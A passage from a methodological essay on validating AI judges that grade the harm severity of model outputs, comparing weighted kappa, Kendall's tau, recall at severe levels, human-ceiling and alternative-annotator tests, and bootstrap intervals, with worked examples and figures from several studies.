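Nawal and colleagues don't state whether their kappas of 0.74 and 0.79 are weighted, but both are probably unweighted. The two human raters gave the same grade to 87% of responses, so an unweighted kappa of 0.79 implies chance agreement of about 38%, which is ordinary for a sample with many refusals. If 0.79 were a quadratically weighted kappa, the raters would typically have to differ by two and a half to three levels when they disagreed, assuming that grades in the sample varied about as much as in the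 main experiment.

In another check from the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro regraded about 800 responses, and its quadratic kappa with GPT-4o was 0.889. A quadratic kappa of 0.889 and an unweighted kappa of 0.74 can describe equally good agreement, so this result doesn't show that the two AI judges agree better with each other than GPT-4o does with people.

The comparison between the two AI judges is still informative, because Nawal and colleagues also report Pearson's correlation, which equals the quadratic kappa at 0.889. If one judge had graded consistently higher, quadratic kappa would have been lower than Pearson's correlation, so the two judges' mean grades must be less than a tenth of a level apart. GPT-4o and Gemini disagreed 65 times about whether a response reached level 3, and each was the harsher judge in about half of those cases (a 33 to 32 split).

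Nawal and colleagues compared AI judges with human raters but report only that they found no directional bias. Two AI judges can agree with each other on severity levels and still both differ from people by a similar amount in the same direction, as most models did when rating hate speech.

### The human ceiling

A kappa of 0.74 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree on the same task. Researchers often use agreement between human raters as a benchmark, called the human ceiling. If two careful people reach a kappa of only 0.5 with each other, failing to reach 0.8 is not a good reason to reject an AI judge.

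Nawal and colleagues make the most direct comparison of the four studies. Their judge has a kappa of 0.74 with one annotator, and a second annotator has a kappa of 0.79 with the first. Both figures compare one set of individual grades with another. The judge agrees with the first annotator almost as closely as the second annotator does, and with 400 responses the gap of 0.05 could be chance.

*MHSafeEval* doesn't report how far its two experts agreed, but its other results imply a kappa of at most 0.41. Both experts judged 86 dialogues, and both called 62 of these harmful. Each of the other 24 was therefore called harmless by at least one expert. Across all the dialogues each judged, expert A called 9 harmless and expert B 23, which makes 32 harmless verdicts. At most 8 of the 24 dialogues can have received two of these verdicts, so the experts disagreed on at least 16.

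GPT-4o-mini's kappas of 0.33 and 0.39 with the two experts may be about as high as the experts' kappa with each other. Because the experts don't agree closely, no judge could agree closely with both. Clearer definitions of harm might improve agreement more than a better judge would.

High agreement between human raters doesn't prove that they are right. The two raters in the psychosis study had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, and their kappa of 0.80 shows that they applied the questions in much the same way. They could share a misunderstanding that a psychiatrist would notice, and an AI judge that copied it would agree with them more than one that didn't.

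*Judge's Verdict* (2025) used human agreement to set a pass mark for 54 AI judges that scored answers for accuracy. The first test required a strong correlation with human scores, and 36 judges passed. The second compared each judge's kappa with the kappas between human raters, and 27 of those 36 passed. The share that failed the second test depends on both pass marks, but the result shows that a correlation test alone can let through many judges that an agreement test would reject.

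### Pooled labels and split ratings

Most studies with several raters combine their ratings into one label, usually a median, a mean or a majority vote, and compare the judge with that. Combining ratings cancels out some individual errors, but the human ceiling usually compares one person's ratings with another's, where those errors remain. This makes the ceiling harder to use.

In the psychosis study, Reese and colleagues compare their judges with a consensus that the two raters reached by discussing their disagreements. When the raters disagree on a yes/no question, the consensus matches one of them, so on average each rater differs from it half as often as from the other rater. The raters' kappa with each other is 0.80, so their kappa with the consensus would be about 0.90. Gemini's 0.75 is 0.05 below the first figure and 0.15 below the second. But the 0.90 is inflated because the raters'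 own answers determined the consensus. A fair comparison would need a third rater who had no part in it.

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with five human labels for each item. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the humans and 0.72 between the human majority and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model seemed to be as good as a person. The results looked very different when the researchers sorted the items by how much the humans agreed.

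| Items | Share of items | Human–human alpha | Judge–majority alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five humans agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model beat the human figure only on the items that people disputed. Elangovan and colleagues show that random labels can do the same. If two people disagree on a yes/no question, their agreement on that item is zero, while a coin toss matches each of them half the time. The researchers found a similar pattern in 1-to-5 ratings of summaries, using Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation as well as alpha, so switching to a rank correlation doesn't avoid the problem.

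*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing human comparison by measuring how well each person's ratings match the median of the other raters' ratings. Its data come from software engineering and cover code summaries, code readability, and commit messages, in which programmers describe a change they have made. All the figures in the next table are ordinal alphas.

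| Ratings | Judge | Judge and pooled label | Two humans | Held-out human and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code, nine raters | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Commit messages, explaining why, six raters | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, most disputed half | GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

In every row the judge beats the usual human ceiling. Against the held-out human, it falls behind in the first two rows, and its lead in the third shrinks from 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06. (The shortfall for readability is not significant either.)

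Comparing a judge with a held-out human can still favor the judge if the items were chosen because people disagree on them. That selection guarantees low human agreement but doesn't take the judge's grades into account. On the most disputed Python code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.41, against −0.02 for a held-out human. To test for this effect, He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place and used the other two raters to determine which summaries counted as disputed. The human "judge" beat the remaining raters by 0.39, while GPT-4-turbo beat them by 0.30 under the same conditions.

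Selecting items on which everyone agrees also distorts the comparison. The human alpha in Elangovan and colleagues' second row is 1.00 by definition, which exaggerates how far the judge falls short. When He and colleagues selected commit messages on which five raters agreed and then looked at the sixth, the human alpha was 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining the reason. A perfect score was therefore not a realistic target, though GPT-4 still did significantly worse.

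In the simplest comparison, which avoids pooling, He and colleagues also treated the judge as one more rater and compared its average alpha with individual humans to the average alpha between pairs of humans. Humans agreed more with each other than with the judge in all nine comparisons across the three tasks, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges.

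These results may not hold for harm grading, where obvious refusals probably account for much of the agreement. The same method can still be used there if the researchers have kept each person's ratings.

### What a median does to tau and kappa

Combining raters' scores by taking the median changes how often each score appears. If three raters each independently give a borderline output a 1 in 30% of cases and a 0 otherwise, their median will be 1 in only 22% of cases. With nine such raters, it will be 1 in 10%. An AI judge that behaved exactly like one of these raters would therefore give 1s more often than the pooled label does, and this apparent offset would lower kappa.

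Taking the median also changes which outputs tie. Ratings of 0, 0 and 3 have the same median as 0, 0 and 0, so the two outputs tie at level 0. If a judge gives the first output a 3, that rating counts as the largest possible error in weighted kappa. Tau-b also falls, because the judge has ordered a pair that the humans tied and may have ranked the output above others with a higher median. But one of the three raters agreed with the judge, and in a safety sample that rater may be the only one who spotted the harm.

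These effects can lower a judge's score, but the gain from individual errors cancelling out is usually larger. The hypothetical results below show by how much, for a large sample with the same mix of true severity levels as the 100-output example (60%, 20%, 12% and 8%). Each rater gives the true level 80% of the time, one level too high 10% of the time, and one level too low 10% of the time. At the lowest and highest levels, where only one of these errors is possible, the rater is right 90% of the time. The AI judge is as accurate as one rater.

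| | One rater and another | Judge and the median of three |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 77% | 84% |
| Tau-b | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Linear kappa | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Pairs tied by the human standard | 39% | 41% |

The judge agrees with humans more than they agree with each other on every statistic, although it is no better at rating than any of them. A claim that an AI judge agrees with humans "better than humans agree with each other" may therefore not mean that the judge rates better than a person does.

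With an even number of raters, the median can fall halfway between two levels, as it often did with the six raters of commit messages. Rounding these medians down makes the judge look harsher, and rounding them up makes it look more lenient. Averaging three ratings causes a similar problem for tau. Ratings of 0, 0 and 1 average 0.33, which ranks that output above one with three 0s, so a judge that reasonably gives both outputs a 0 fails to order the pair.

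He and colleagues propose a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, which uses the individual ratings and builds the ceiling into the scale:

HCA = Σ w × (R − J) / Σ w × (R − H)

For each item, J is the average distance between the judge's score and the human ratings, and H is the average distance between the human ratings. R is the average distance between the human ratings and a score drawn at random from all the human ratings in the dataset. The weight w equals R − H, or zero if that is negative. A judge gets 0 if it is no closer to the human ratings than random scores are, and 1 if it is as close to them as they are to each other.

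If the human raters in the 100-output example had been unanimous, HCA would be 0.32 for Judge A, 0.75 for Judge B and 0.69 for Judge C. Linear kappa ranks the judges in the same order, which is unsurprising because both measures count the levels between two ratings and so assume equal steps. But Judge B's HCA is lower than its linear kappa of 0.86. Random scores are seldom close to 3 when most ratings are 0, so HCA gives each output at level 3 more than three times the weight of a harmless one.

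The weights also remove the most disputed items. With the same mix of levels, an output rated 0, 0 and 3 gets a weight of zero, because its raters differ from each other more than random scores would differ from theirs. He and colleagues recommend reporting disputed items separately and keeping them for human review. This is essential for harm ratings, since an output like this one, which one of three raters put at the worst level, would otherwise have no effect on the judge's score.

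## Which statistic fits which use of the judge

A person can look again at an output that one of three raters put at the worst level, but most grades go straight into a result that nobody checks by hand. What that result is determines which statistic a team should rely on. The argument for weighted kappa has four premises:

- Safety reports use the severity levels themselves, not just the order of the outputs.
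- A large error matters more than a small one.
- An offset in the judge's grades changes the reported result.
- Kendall's tau doesn't respond to an offset.

### How far the premises hold

Levels and offsets matter when answers must reach a pass mark. *BenGER* passes a legal exam answer if the judge gives it at least 50 of 100 points. On its larger set of exam cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro average within two points of that mark, and 45% to 50% of their answers pass. A judge that scored every answer a few points lower would fail many more of them without changing their order.

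In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), an AI judge rated sessions with voice assistants on eight qualities. For one of them, how well the assistant adapted its speaking rate, the judge agreed with the human raters on the ranking of sessions about as well as they agreed with one another. But its ratings were often more than a point away from the human average. The paper calls this rating "rank-reliable yet not deployable as a standalone metric".

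The usual argument for penalizing large errors more heavily comes from hospital triage, in which nurses sort patients by urgency. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool and routine triage* justifies quadratic weights on the grounds that labeling a red (most urgent) patient green is worse than labeling them yellow. This argument supports any penalty that grows with the size of the error, including a linear one, and it doesn't apply to every use of the judge. If a developer fails every output at level 2 or above, grading a 3 as a 2 doesn't change the decision, but grading a 2 as a 1 lets a harmful output through.

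Tau can't detect a constant offset between the judge's grades and the humans' unless the offset merges levels, as Judge A's does at the top of the scale. Tau therefore isn't enough on its own, but the statistic added to it doesn't have to be weighted kappa. The difference between the judge's and the humans' mean grades measures an offset directly and gives its direction, whereas weighted kappa mixes the offset with every other kind of error.

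### Five uses of a judge

The next table applies the premises to five common uses of harm grades.

| Use | Does the size of an error matter? | Does an offset matter? | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models by mean grade | Yes, through the means | Only if it differs between models | Model-level tau, and the mean error for each model |
| Picking the most harmful outputs for review | Only if it moves an output in or out of the batch | Only if it merges levels | Share of the worst outputs that reach a reviewer |
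| Flagging outputs above a threshold | Only if the error crosses the threshold | Yes | Misses and false alarms at the threshold |
| Reporting average severity | Yes, but opposite errors cancel | Yes | Difference in mean grades |
| Catching the worst cases | Any miss matters | An upward offset can even help | Share of the worst outputs graded at the top level |

A judge that grades outputs 0.9 of a level too high will still rank models correctly if the error is the same for every model, but may not if it affects only models that add long warnings. Model-level tau tests the ranking, but it is usually computed from very few models. Comparing the judge's mean error across models uses the data better, because it can reveal an uneven offset before that offset changes the order of any two models.

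When a team picks outputs for review, the best judge depends on how many outputs people can read. Judge B finds only four of the eight worst outputs but puts them first, while Judge A's top grade covers all eight and twelve milder ones. Judge B is therefore better for a team that can read fewer than ten outputs and Judge A for one that can read more. Neither tau nor kappa takes reading capacity into account. (For choosing one response per prompt, tau-a is the better version of tau.)

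An offset in a judge's scores changes which outputs cross a threshold, but the team can often correct for this by moving the threshold. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* recommends asking the judge for a graded verdict and applying one's own cutoff, because comparing judges at their default cutoffs can rank them in the wrong order. Judge A flags 40 outputs at level 2 or above, twice as many as the humans. With the cutoff at 3, it flags exactly the 20 outputs that the humans put at level 2 or above. Judge A's tau-b of 0.98 was a better indication that moving the cutoff would work than its quadratic kappa of 0.62.

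Weighted kappa can mislead when a judge is used to estimate average severity. The average does use the levels and shift with any offset, which fits the argument for kappa, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, while kappa penalizes them all. Judge C gets eight times as many outputs wrong as Judge B, yet its mean grade of 0.60 is closer to the humans' 0.68 than Judge B's 0.56 is. Shuffling the human grades among the outputs would give exactly the right average but a kappa of about 0.

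Agreement on single outputs still matters here, because an average that is right only when errors cancel out may be wrong for the next model. Judge C would report an average of 0 for a model whose outputs were all at level 1, and 3 for a model whose outputs were all at level 2. This is probably the best argument for weighted kappa. It isn't the most direct check for any of the five uses, but a judge that gives most outputs the right level will serve several of them reasonably well. Kappa is therefore a sensible choice when a team doesn't yet know how it will use the grades, or responds differently to each level.

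### When order is enough

Some researchers think rank measures suit ordinal ratings better in general. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) argue this for human ratings of computer-generated text. They say it is unrealistic to expect identical scores, because two people can hold different but equally valid views of how fluent a sentence is. They ask instead whether one person's scores predict the other's.

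In Amidei and colleagues' largest example, three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.52, below a common cutoff for usable ratings. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second consistently scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second. Amidei and colleagues conclude that the ratings are reliable.

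The two coefficients exaggerate the contrast, since gamma drops every tied pair and Fleiss' kappa treats a one-point disagreement as a complete mismatch. But the experts seem to have differed mainly in strictness. Whether that is harmless depends on the rubric. A rater who gives a fatal outcome a 2 has made a mistake if level 3 means "fatal", but may simply be stricter about the word "very" if level 3 means "very harmful". Amidei and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of coefficient, using agreement coefficients to improve the guidelines and correlation coefficients to check whether the raters follow a consistent pattern.

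An ordinal scale has labels as well as an order, and checking whether two raters chose the same label requires no assumption about the distances between labels. The related argument that a statistic should use only order, because ordinal data contain nothing else, therefore counts against particular weights but not against measuring agreement. Pradhan and colleagues take roughly the order-only view when they say that Llama 2 beats Prometheus 2 8x7B where preserving rank is crucial. Llama 2 has a higher tau (0.61 against 0.46) but a lower Krippendorff's alpha (0.32 against 0.43).

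The case for tau is stronger when a team plans to recalibrate the judge by mapping its grades to new ones. This mapping can remove an offset, but it usually can't fix a wrong order or separate levels the judge has merged. The team still needs kappa or the mean difference afterwards to check whether the correction worked. It should estimate the correction on one part of the human-rated sample and test it on another.

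Such a correction may not hold if the grading scale changes. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* had models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. On subjective tasks, many models' scores were noticeably inconsistent across scales, even after conversion to a common range.

A judge may also give different grades when it repeats the same task. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times on each summary, asking only whether the summary was consistent with its source. Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's runs was 0.79 for Qwen 3, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.33 for Llama 3.1. Subtracting a constant can't remove this variation, but averaging several runs can reduce it.

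### Rare severe misses

Neither tau nor kappa protects against the failure that many safety teams fear most, a judge that misses the worst outputs, even when kappa's weights are based on harm. Suppose a team assigns harm values of 0, 1, 3 and 10 to levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and sets each penalty equal to the difference in harm value between the two grades. Grading a 3 as a 0 then carries ten times the penalty of grading a 1 as a 0.

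| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed penalty | 184 | 40 | 104 |
| Penalty expected by chance | 321.6 | 185.9 | 281.6 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Recall at level 3 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Milder outputs graded 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Recall for a severity level is the share of the outputs human raters put at that level that the judge puts there too. Judge B has the highest kappa even though it misses half of the worst outputs and the other two judges miss none.

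One cause is that the weights are symmetric. Grading a 2 as a 3 adds a penalty of 7, the same as grading a 3 as a 2. Judges A and C each make the first mistake 12 times, for a penalty of 84 each, while Judge B's four misses add up to only 40. In practice, a reviewer might need an hour to check the 12 false alarms, while one of the misses might be a working plan for an attack.

Raising the value of the top level further doesn't help. Kappa then approaches its value for the single question "Is it level 3?", which is 0.65 for Judge B and 0.52 for the other two. No set of rising harm values can put Judge A ahead of Judge B, because Judge B's lowest kappa at any cut of the scale is higher than Judge A's highest.

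Triage studies show the same problem with real raters. In *Evaluating implementation of the Emergency Severity Index in a Belgian hospital*, nurses sorted written cases into five levels, where 1 is the most urgent. Quadratic kappa against the reference answers was 0.92, but the nurses misclassified 37.8% of the level 2 cases, nearly always as less urgent than they were.

A set of weights designed for triage lowered the Belgian kappa to 0.79. *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability* (van der Wulp and van Stel) reports a similar effect. But weights that reflect clinical priorities can also raise kappa. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* (Cairós-Ventura, Novo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2019) gave no credit for any disagreement involving the most urgent level, but 95% credit for confusing levels 3 and 4 and 99%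 for confusing levels 4 and 5.

With these weights, kappa between a nurse and the physicians' standard was 0.88, although they agreed exactly on only 55% of 240 patients. The published agreement table gives a quadratic kappa of 0.67 and a linear kappa of 0.47. The special weights raise kappa because most disagreements were at the less urgent levels, where the weights barely penalize them. Cairós-Ventura and colleagues also report recall, which is more informative about safety. The nurse identified eight of the nine patients at the two most urgent levels.

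### What asymmetric weights can repair

A team can remove the symmetry by penalizing grades that are too low more heavily than grades that are too high. The next table uses the same harm values of 0, 1, 3 and 10 but multiplies the penalty for these low grades by a factor.

| Factor for grading too low | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
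| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Judge B falls from first place to last once the factor reaches about 5. So asymmetric weights can rank the judges as a cautious team would, provided the team can defend the factor it chose. But Judge B's kappa stays at or above 0.64 however large the factor is, so someone who saw only that number might think the judge acceptable. Judge A's kappa reaches 0.80 even though it grades 92 of 100 outputs too high.

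Weighted kappa also still averages over all outputs when its weights are asymmetric. Suppose a sample has 1,000 outputs: 650 at level 0, 220 at level 1, 128 at level 2 and two at level 3. A judge grades everything correctly except the two at level 3, which it rates as harmless, so its recall at that level is zero.

| Statistic | Score |
|---|---|
| Tau-b | 0.99 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.98 |
| Kappa with harm values, grading too low penalized tenfold | 0.96 |

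With symmetric weights, kappa would fall to 0.5 only if the step from level 2 to level 3 counted about 450 times as much as the first step. Mirhaghi (2015) raised the same problem in *Comment on Alquraini et al.*, a letter about a triage scale, arguing that when critically ill patients are rare, extreme errors hardly affect weighted kappa, so the scale looks more reliable than it is.

A simpler approach is to require a minimum recall at the severe levels first, then use tau or kappa to choose among the judges that reach it. In the 100-output example, this removes Judge B and leaves Judge C, which has the higher kappa, and Judge A, which has the higher tau-b. Judge C is the better choice if the team will use the grades as they are, and Judge A is better if the team will recalibrate them. The recall requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, because a judge that graded every output 3 would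 also catch all eight severe outputs.

### Could the judge replace a rater?

The alternative annotator test checks whether a judge could acceptably replace one of the human raters, which is a different criterion from association or agreement. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for at least three raters and about 50 to 100 items.

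The test leaves out each rater in turn and compares both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters, item by item. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer. For numerical scores, it depends on the squared distance from theirs. The test then calculates two proportions:

- J, the share of items on which the judge is at least as close to the others as the left-out rater is
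- H, the share on which the left-out rater is at least as close as the judge

Items on which the judge and the left-out rater are equally close count toward both J and H. The judge beats that rater if J is significantly greater than H − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of an AI judge, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for multiple comparisons.

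The test holds the judge to the level of agreement among the human raters, so a judge can pass with modest agreement on a task where people disagree. *BenGER* reports that two judges passed on human-written exam answers, while its main judge had a kappa of 0.60 with the human graders. The test works poorly if many people each rate only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, which left too little data to test the judge against any one of them.

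Skewed ratings are a more serious problem for harm grading. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, humans rated whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, and 89% of those ratings were 5 out of 5. Mistral, a small model, was the only judge to pass the test for factual consistency, even though its correlation with the humans across the whole dataset was only 0.12. Like the humans, it gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues see some merit in this result because Mistral's distribution of scores matched the human one, but they also propose reweighting the items when labels are imbalanced.

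Without reweighting, a judge that never finds harm can pass. Suppose three raters agree on all 100 outputs and put 95 of them at level 0. For a judge that always answers 0, J is 0.95 and H is 1. The gap of 0.05 is significantly smaller than 0.1, the strictest suggested allowance, so the judge beats all three raters. If the humans in the original 100-output example were three unanimous raters, Judge B would also pass, and Judges A and C would fail.

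*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces this comparison with one based on Krippendorff's alpha. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items and at least three human ratings for each, swaps one of the ratings for the judge's, and recalculates alpha. With a standard panel of three ratings, the judge passes if the swap almost never increases disagreement (one minus alpha) by more than 10%. The same people don't have to rate every item. In the paper's experiments, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed, or 95 if each judge used its best prompt.

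The correction for chance makes it much harder for a judge to pass this version by always giving the most common rating. If the five harmful outputs in the 95% harmless sample all have the same severity level, the judge that always answers 0 lowers alpha from 1 to 0.48 and fails. But Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters, because the test measures what the raters share. If only a minority can recognize a certain kind of harm, a judge may pass without recognizing it.

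### What to report

The agreement table is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate every version of kappa and pooled tau from it. A full report of a harm judge's validation would include:

- the agreement table with both sets of marginals, and the two mean grades
- the weights used for kappa, and ideally the result with other reasonable weights
- the version of tau, and whether it compares outputs within prompts or across them
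- recall at each severe level, as counts, with the number of milder outputs graded that high
- refused, unreadable or missing grades, counted separately for each human level
- an interval for each main result

*Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, a study of how hospital staff talk to patients, is a good model for choosing kappa's weights. It treats the seriousness of a disagreement as depending on where it falls on the scale, so it introduces several sets of weights and shows how much kappa changes between them.

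Missing grades can hide the cases that a harm judge is meant to find. A model may refuse to grade an output because the output is so harmful, or a provider's filter may block the request. (Filters blocked a few questions in *BenGER*, even though they are only law exam questions.) Suppose Judge B had refused to grade the four outputs that it called harmless. If the researchers dropped those four, the other 96 grades would all match, and tau-b, every kappa and recall at level 3 would be perfect, even though the judge had failed to grade half of the worst outputs.

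When the judge refuses to rate an output, the refusal counts as a flag if the output would go to a person in use, and as a miss if it would pass through. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend checking whether missing verdicts are more common for some prompts or for harder items. They add that a change in the rate of missing verdicts is often the earliest sign that a judge's prompt has become unstable.

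Intervals matter because agreement figures are less precise than two decimal places suggest. In *MedBench v5* (2026), quadratic kappa between an automatic score and human ratings of medical answers was 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.43, even with 440 items. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which draws many samples of the same size from the original data, allowing repeats, recalculates kappa for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

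Outputs from the same prompt often share an error, so the bootstrap should draw whole prompts, with all their outputs. Suppose the 100 outputs come from 25 prompts with four outputs each, and Judge B's four misses are all on one prompt. About 2% of the bootstrap samples will contain no misses if researchers draw single outputs, but 36% will if they draw whole prompts. The judge looks perfect in those samples, so drawing prompts extends the interval for kappa up to 1. This correctly reflects that the evidence against Judge B comes from a single prompt.

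However, a bootstrap can't produce an error that the original sample doesn't contain. Judge A caught all eight severe outputs, so every resample will also show perfect recall and the interval will have no width. An exact binomial interval is better here, and it runs from 63% to 100% if the eight outputs are independent. A judge would have to catch about 35 severe outputs without a miss to raise the lower limit to 90%.
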